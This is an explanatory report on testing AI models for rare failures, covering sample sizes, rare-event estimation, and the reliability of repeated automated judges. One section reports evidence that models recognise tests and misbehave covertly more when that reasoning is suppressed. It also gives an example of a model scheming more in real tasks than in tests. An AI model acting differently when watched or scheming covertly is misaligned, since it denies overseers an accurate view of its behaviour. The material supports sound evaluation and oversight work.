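Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025 on models that are no longer the strongest. Later studies haven't repeated the whole experiment on current models, but several provide evidence relevant to its conclusion.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Mehta counted the tasks on which a model submitted a proposed fix in all five runs and every fix failed.

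| Model | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five failed fixes | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, so the remaining 32% of its failures must have come from tasks it solved at least once. Its error-incoherence on whole tasks is therefore at most 0.32. Gemini's low figure is harder to interpret because Gemini submitted nothing in 30% of its runs, and the table leaves out tasks where that happened.

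Mehta argues that the agents produced the same wrong fix each time because they misread the problem in the same way. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the failures recur. GPT-5's failed fixes for one task had a text overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated tasks. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to touch the same code, so they would overlap more than unrelated fixes even if the agent had made different mistakes.

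Mehta also found that tasks with repeated failures tended to have shorter runs, which fits the Hot Mess result about length. The correlation was weak (−0.26), and some of it may reflect differences between models, since GPT-5 took about 10 steps per run and Gemini about 79.

Agents that use a wider range of software also often fail erratically. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analysed 22 models on the 108 tasks of Toolathlon, with three runs for each combination of model and task. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations, or about 22%, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Three runs will miss some variation, so the true share is probably higher.

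The strongest current models' remaining errors on easy questions may be mostly systematic. In Kelly and colleagues' results from Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing mostly the same few questions, whereas the weaker GPT-6 Luna varied much more. A simple rule that smarter models fail more erratically would predict the opposite, though the results offer little evidence about long tasks.

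Newer models also seem steady in the positions they take. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, 175 clear questions 20 times each. The questions covered subjects such as drink-driving and what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Another model grouped the replies by position, placing two replies in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The average entropy across these groups was 0.06 nats, and the models took the same position in all 20 runs on 71% to 94% of the questions.

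In the Hot Mess study, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every run of one question about being disconnected. The researchers picked that example for its high variance. Forcing a choice between two letters can also make answers vary when a model has no preference or finds the question unclear. Graham and colleagues let models answer in their own words, so a model that said in every run that it had no preference would count as consistent. They caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent, partly because they chose questions that developers already train models to answer in a settled way.

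Safety researchers often make a model misbehave by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and study it as a stand-in for a misaligned AI. In the same test, a version of GPT-4.1 trained this way gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was, while ordinary GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Mixing harmless examples into the training data restored consistency in two other models fine-tuned on politically slanted answers about economics. Models that contradict themselves this much are doubtful stand-ins for an AI that consistently pursues one wrong goal.

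## How many runs does an overseer need to find a rare failure?

About 3,000 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, and about three million give the same chance for one that happens once in a million. An overseer, meaning a person, organisation or automated system that checks an AI model's behaviour, can rarely do millions of runs. But a popular chatbot answers far more messages than that every day, so its users can meet failures that testing missed.

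Suppose an agent pays an invoice to the wrong account with probability p in each run. It gets a single run right with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the formula for pass@k with failures in place of successes. To find the number of runs that makes the chance 95%, set (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and take logarithms:

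n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Probability of failure per run | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | about 3 million |

### What a clean record allows

The same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If the true rate were 3/n, a test of n runs would show no failures only about 5% of the time. A test without failures is therefore strong evidence against rates above 3/n, but any lower rate remains plausible. After 30 runs without a failure, the limit is 10%, or 9.5% without the approximation. An agent that pays the wrong account once in 20 runs would pass a 30-run test 21% of the time.

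The same applies to published results with no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. That result is still consistent with a misgrading rate as high as about 1 in 930.

An overseer also can't tell which of two models is safer if neither fails in testing. Reichherzer and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret values safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs of each version, before and after training, typically produced no failures, so they didn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

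Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. A test of 3,000 runs with no failures, even on perfectly representative messages, would be compatible with 2.5 million failures a day.

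Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes more runs than seeing it once. Liu and colleagues suggest about a million runs for a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Those runs would produce about ten failures, and a count that small typically differs from the expected number by about a third. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that near-perfect benchmark scores hide differences in failure rate. A model that is right 99.999% of the time fails a hundredth as often as one that is right 99.9% of the time, but on a 1,000-question test their scores would typically differ by about one question.

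### What a few runs per prompt miss

Safety tests usually run each prompt once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. The requests were plain questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and did not try to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

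| Model | One run at temperature 0 | 10,000 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably overstates the danger somewhat, because another model decided which replies were harmful, and more runs give that grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model being tested never misbehaved.

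Some studies recommend far fewer runs, but for easier purposes than finding rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared small samples of Llama 3.1 8B's replies with the majority of 20 replies to the same prompt. A single reply matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and three replies matched it 95% of the time. But a model that refuses 18 times and complies twice counts as safe under a majority rule, even though at that rate someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

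*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 runs, and suggests stopping there to save money. That may be enough for common failures, but 50 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6%. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the need for more runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful replies at every temperature tested, and found that very small samples understated the risk.

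### Many runs of one prompt, or one run of many?

Using a different prompt for each run is usually the better way to see at least one failure. Suppose 1% of prompts cause a failure in 10% of runs and the rest never do, so the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Running 3,000 randomly chosen prompts once each gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Running 30 randomly chosen prompts 100 times each also takes 3,000 runs but gives only a 26% chance, because the 30 prompts probably include none that can cause a failure.

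Small changes in wording can reveal a failure that a million repeats of the original prompt would probably miss. Angell and colleagues used the model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A million runs of the original would have only about a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, while ten runs of the rewording would have a 96% chance. The worst of 25 rewordings doesn't show the typical effect, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that one prompt's failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment.

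Variety also helps when measuring an average score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of calls among questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan used all the questions first and then varied the wording, which roughly halved the error when the number of calls was large.

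Some repetition can still be worthwhile for estimating average scores. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between runs of the same task to work out how precise a score is. When the runs agree, the confidence interval can be narrower. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% for the same number of outputs (1,100). But a few matching runs give almost no information about a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

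An overseer who needs to know whether a particular prompt is safe has to run it more than once. Someone trying to misuse a model can resend a request many times and needs only one harmful reply. Developers also need to know which prompts can produce failures before they can fix those failures.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

An overseer can run every prompt a few times, then focus on those that look most suspicious. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They ran each prompt five times, then another 150 times separately to check what the first five runs had missed.

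| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to measure the average rate of unsafe replies, but they missed about half of the prompts that could cause an unsafe reply in Qwen and more than two-thirds of those in Gemma. This is because five runs will usually miss a prompt that rarely fails. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs, but a 78% chance in 150.

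Broadwater and Broadwater then took only the prompts with five clean runs and ranked them by risk, using a program trained on the first runs to identify which kinds of wording and subject tended to cause failures. For Qwen, 41% of the top tenth failed in the 150-run test, compared with 16% of all the clean prompts. Testing that tenth would take about 74,000 runs and find 201 dangerous prompts, or one per 370 runs, while testing all the clean prompts would find one per 935 runs or so.

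Much of this benefit doesn't require a trained program. For Qwen, the program found 2.5 times as many failures as random selection, while ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed found 2.4 times as many. For Gemma, the program found 1.9 times as many.

About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth, so a low ranking does not prove safety. The automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 replies, so some of the hidden failures are probably grading errors, and the program may have partly learned to predict those errors.

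### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Extra runs show how close a prompt is to causing trouble, even if it hasn't yet done so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic and university researchers, use this to predict failures among far more prompts than they test. Their method works like this:

1. Estimate the probability that each test prompt causes the failure.
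2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve that relates these probabilities to how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The curve is

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−B)

where A and B are constants fitted to the ten prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. When n grew tenfold, the exponent shrank from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its size. If that continues, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.56%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore give warning of a prompt that it probably didn't include.

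Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which assumed the prompts' scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

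Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation instead of repeated runs, but a real reply can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues ran each prompt 100 to 500 times and counted the replies that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. Counting replies comes closer to measuring what an overseer wants to know, but it takes so many runs that the method loses much of its efficiency.

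The forecast also depends on the test including the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

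Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a rare type of prompt may be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The fitted curve then describes only the ordinary prompts, and repeating those prompts will not correct it. They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the curve more closely. Developers can do this, but an outside overseer has to test the model as it is.

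### Making failures more common, then correcting the estimate

Overseers with access to a model's internal workings can create a less safe version, in which the failure is common, and then calculate how rare it is in the original. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They change the model's internal state to make harmful replies more likely, and give each harmful reply a weight:

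weight = (probability in the original model)/(probability in the unsafe version)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply in 20% of runs, while the original gives it in 0.01%. Each such reply gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 runs will produce it, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's rate of 0.01%. Plain sampling of the original would probably have found nothing in 500 runs. In the study's tests, importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs.

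Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the original model with an unsafe version in various proportions. They measure how often mixtures with a large unsafe share fail, plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the unsafe share, and extend the line to estimate the original model's failure rate. For Qwen 3 4B, this method predicted which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. That test measures how well the method ranks requests, which is easier than estimating each failure rate accurately.

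Methods of this kind can give wrong estimates if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. A commenter on the post imagines a model that calls the user a numbskull once in a million runs and a buffoon once in 100,000. If the unsafe version's only insult is "numbskull", the method will estimate one insult in a million runs, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, makes failures common by reversing the changes that safety training made to the model's token probabilities, then going further in the same direction. The amplification level is −1 for the model after safety training, 0 for the model before it, and above 0 when the method goes further. ALE takes about 1,000 runs at one level where failures are common, and uses the token probabilities of the failed runs to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the level decreases.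 If 12% of runs fail at level 4 and each step down divides the rate by five, the rate is 0.019% at level 0 and 0.004% at level −1.

Across 41 tests on Qwen3-8B, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. Importance sampling was more accurate when the failures all took the same form, as with the equality test for secret codes. On one longer programming task, however, none of the failures seen in the original appeared in the amplified batch. Importance sampling's estimate was nearly 80 times too low, while ALE's was only 31% too high. But ALE's estimate for the same task at an earlier stage of training was five times too high, and its estimate for a different task was eight times too low. All the tests used short pieces of code from one small model, so ALE's accuracy on long conversations or agents is unknown.

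Liu and colleagues start many replies from the original model rather than an unsafe version, pause them partway and group them by how likely they look to end in failure. They copy the replies that look most likely to fail and drop some of the rest, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its share of the probability. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished replies look dangerous. The method might continue a total of 50 copies of those two, with a combined weight of 2%. If five of the copies end in failure, they add 5 × 0.02/50, or 0.2 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate. A poor choice of groups makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

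All these methods need access to a model's token probabilities or internal state, which outside overseers of commercial models often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies and approaches a rare failure in stages by varying the prompts. To find out how often a model writes a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, for example, it sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that drew the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the replies as long, and repeats the process with a higher minimum length.

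For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the length threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then to 8,118. Each of these stages kept about a tenth of the prompts, and 33.5% of the last group produced replies that reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling would have found only about one such reply in the same number.

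That figure applies only to an artificial set of prompts, each a string of 40 tokens that the method selects using a second model. Changing the second model shifted some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues say their results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures, as amplified testing does, may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Harmful text can stay on a researcher's computer, but an agent with access to real accounts would need to be tested in a sealed environment.

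### Should repeated runs be routine?

Plain repetition has practical advantages over the cleverer methods. It requires only the ability to send a prompt and read the reply, makes no assumption about the shape of a curve, and gives a limit that anyone can calculate. It also catches moderately rare failures in few runs. If a scenario produces a failure 10% of the time, thirty runs have a 96% chance of showing at least one, compared with 10% for a single run. Testing only once is hard to justify when one failure could do serious harm.

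The cost rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. If an agent's task costs $2 per run, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 costs about $6,000 for a single scenario, and ruling out one above 1 in a million costs about $6 million. An overseer with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating a scenario and testing a new one, which often reveals more.

Repeated runs can all miss the same failure. An agent might pay the wrong account only when an invoice is in a foreign currency. If every test invoice is in dollars, the test won't reveal this failure, whether it has thirty runs or three million. The test will also miss the failure if the grader can't recognise it. The 3/n limit applies only to the conditions tested and the failures that the grader can detect, so it is least informative about a systematic failure with an unusual trigger.

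Test prompts may also differ from real use in subtler ways. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, though they acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to its replies. Prompts from a small public trial would be more realistic than invented ones, but they can also become outdated.

Another difficulty is that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. Anthropic found internal signs of a model treating the situation as a test on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed models' reasoning about whether they were in a test, covert misbehaviour increased.

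Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate how this could affect a safety claim. Suppose the highest acceptable rate of scheming, or covertly working against the developer's wishes, is 10%. A model schemes in 5% of test runs but would do so in 25% of real tasks. It passes the test, and more runs would only measure the 5% more precisely. The figures are invented, and the recognition rates don't show how large the gap between test and real-task behavior is for any real model.

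An overseer can look for such a gap by running the same tasks in an obvious test and in a setting that closely resembles ordinary use. If the rates were 5% and 25%, about 50 runs in each setting would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. It is harder to build a realistic setting that the model doesn't recognise as a test.

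## Should an automated judge be asked more than once?

An automated judge should be asked more than once if the case is close and the verdict matters. Three calls usually give most of the benefit, but repetition removes only the errors that vary from call to call, so a judge that always favours longer answers will still favour them.

An automated judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. Developers use judges to grade answers that have no single correct wording, pick the better of two answers, check an agent's work against a list of requirements, and flag bad behaviour in products already in use. Angell and colleagues, and Broadwater and Broadwater, used them to count unsafe replies. A judge's verdict is also a draw from an answer distribution, so the judge can pass a text on one call and fail the same text on the next.

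### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each model judged every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices differed from its most frequent choice for the same pair. Most tasks had much lower rates of disagreement, but about a quarter had rates above 20%. Rates stayed below 5% for knowledge and role-play tasks, but reached 39% for coding with GPT-4o-mini and 32% for reasoning with GPT-4.1-mini. These differences between categories are rough because each category had only two to four tasks.

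At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to effects such as rounding and batching on the provider's servers. But the test also shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, which could change the verdict of even a judge with no randomness. The answers were also close in quality, which makes flips more likely than in ordinary use.

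*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order fixed. Four judges compared stored answers from ten models with a reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. The table shows the chance that two calls on the same comparison disagree. This measure gives higher figures than Yagubyan's, which counts the calls that go against the majority. If eight of ten calls favour one answer, 20% of calls go against the majority, but 36% of all pairs of calls disagree.

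| Judge | Arena-Hard (500 prompts) | AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two calls disagreed about 40% of the time. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports similar variation for leading models, with 2% to 9% of verdicts changing in repeated tests. Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

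Over hundreds of prompts, most of these flips cancel out. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Even so, asking the judge once per answer is much safer for a benchmark average than for a decision about a single answer.

### What a majority repairs

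If each call to the judge has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three calls is wrong about 10% of the time. Real judges' errors are less evenly spread across cases. Suppose a judge is always right on 70 of 100 cases, always wrong on 10, and right half the time on the other 20. A single call gets 20 cases wrong on average, and so does a majority vote of three. Voting reduces errors only on cases where the judge is usually, but not always, right.

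Asking an automated judge several times seems to improve its accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first few calls. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and should give the correct one the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% with one call per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight, and about 70% of the gain came from the first three calls. At temperature 0, eight calls still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that most of the improvement came from the early calls when judges checked agents' work.

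The scoring rule probably inflates the gain Lail and Markham report, because it counts every tie as an error and averaging eight scores reduced ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Breaking ties at random would have raised the one-call score without extra calls. Still, repetition can be good value when the judge is cheap. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini scored 79.2% and cost only 1.2 times as much as one call to GPT-5.4.

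An automated judge needs many more calls to reach a stable verdict on close cases. In Yagubyan's test, the majority verdict from three calls matched the verdict from all 50 calls 90% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single call. Reaching 95% took eleven calls. On the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took fifteen calls. These figures measure only how stable the verdict is, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

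In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human ratings, and were about 23 and 10 points too high. The raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. These are weak judges by current standards, but stronger ones can have stable biases too. In all ten of Ayyagari's runs on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen's. That looks like self-preference, though the judges may also have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit.

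Some biases show up only when the input changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdict in Ayyagari's test, where the reference answer always came first. But in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) repeated calls and also varied the answer order and the wording of the instructions. They found that order was the largest source of disagreement for the same model. Swapping the order in half of the calls can expose this bias and requires no extra calls. If four calls split evenly because the judge always prefers the first answer, the tie is a reason to distrust the verdict.

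Lowering the temperature can hide a judge's uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose a judge prefers answer A in 60% of calls with one wording of the instructions and in 40% with another. At temperature 0, it may always choose A with the first wording and B with the second. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while the variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold.

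When a judge that flags bad behaviour is asked more than once, acting on any single flag can be better than requiring a majority. Suppose each of three calls independently catches 60% of bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Requiring two flags catches 65% of bad actions and wrongly flags about 0.1% of harmless ones. Acting on any single flag catches 94% of bad actions but wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. That suits a monitor that passes cases to a person, provided that person has time to review the false alarms.

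### Are split verdicts worth a reviewer's time?

In the example with 100 cases, three calls would split on about 15 of the 20 coin-toss cases. The majority verdict would be wrong on half of those, so a person who reviewed all 15 would correct 7.5 of the 20 errors on average, compared with three if they reviewed 15 cases chosen at random. The three calls would never split on the ten cases that the judge always gets wrong.

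In real data, disagreement among a judge's repeated calls is a weaker signal of error. Lail and Markham used the spread of a judge's eight scores to predict which of its verdicts were wrong, and got an AUROC of about 0.60. If the spreads for right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, reviewing the fifth of cases with the widest spread would catch about 29% of errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Lail and Markham also tried using the spread to decide which answers to pass from a cheap judge to an expensive one, but don't recommend it.

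The probability a judge assigns to its verdict may work better, and getting it takes only one call. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a method that accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and passes the rest to a stronger model. The cheap judge's confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when the two answers were similar in style, and 0.76 when style was misleading. Lail and Markham used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

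Disagreement between different judges can also help identify likely errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The judges were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, and their majority was right 63.1% of the time when they split. Reviewing every split case would have caught about 90% of the errors, compared with 68% for the same number of random cases. But the judges split on 681 of 1,000 cases, so this would have spared reviewers only about a third of the cases.

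Ranking cases by risk is more practical. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) does this by combining the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between each judge's confidence and what the other judges' verdicts predict, and sensitivity to changes such as swapping the answers. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the panel was wrong 34.3% of the time overall but 19.5% of the time in the half ranked safest. A reviewer who is always right would therefore catch about 72% of the errors by checking the other half, compared with 50% by checking a random half. On MMLU questions, the same reviewer would catch about 86% by checking the riskier half.

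People often disagree about such cases too, but a judge's split verdicts don't reliably show which ones people disagree on. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's answer distribution with the spread of human ratings. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. The correlation between disagreement within Kohli's panel and disagreement among people was only a little stronger, at 0.30. Studies that pool human ratings into one label can also hide disagreement among people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that this pooling often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans.

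If experts are divided, asking one more won't settle the case. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) therefore tried to separate the experts' disagreement from the judge's ignorance. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how 100 people's labels would divide on each of 3,113 sentence pairs, and a statistical model estimated how far to trust each prediction. Getting more human labels for the 10% of pairs with the greatest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, versus 8.2 for the 10% with the greatest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the extra modelling added little here.

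### Three calls or three judges?

Different judges can correct one another's biases, which repeated calls to one judge can't do. Yagubyan's two judges still preferred different outcomes on 7 of the 29 tasks after 50 calls each, so more calls would probably not have brought them together. How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Kohli measures this with the effective number of independent votes:

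k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and every vote counts in full. If all the judges err on exactly the same cases, r is 1 and the whole panel is worth one vote. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only about 2.2 votes.

By the same formula, three such judges are worth about 1.7 votes, and three calls to one steady judge are worth less. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of cases, and on 5% of cases one of two calls is right and the other wrong. The correlation between the two calls' errors is then 1 − 0.05/(2 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 0.88, and three calls are worth about 1.1 votes. At a higher temperature the calls would differ more and count for more votes, but each call would be noisier.

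Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.56 among accurate leading models, at which three models would count as only 1.4 independent votes. Of the combinations it tested, mixing leading models with open-weight ones gave the most independent votes and the most accurate majority decisions.

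Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels used as the answer key. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that another kind of model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so. The paper suggests that in such cases the written criterion may clearly support one answer while the human label gives another.

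A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with an average of 67.5% for its members and 71.8% for the best one. On a second dataset, however, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. Three different judges are therefore the safer choice when nobody knows which is best. If testing on cases with known answers shows that one judge is clearly better, calling that judge three times makes more sense.

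### Is the noise in the judge or the system?

When a system's score changes between runs, as it did on LiveMCPBench, the system may have done something different, or the judge may have graded the same work differently. An evaluator can separate the two by saving each output and grading it several times, because any variation between grades of the same output must come from the judge.

Suppose an agent does a task well in 70% of runs, and each call to the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability 0.1. Regrading one saved output gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the agent runs again each time and the judge grades each output once, the chance of a pass is

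0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and the variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. The judge is therefore responsible for 0.09 of the 0.224, or 40%, and the agent for the rest. An evaluator can also hold the judge nearly fixed by averaging many grades of each output, so that what remains is almost entirely variation in the agent.

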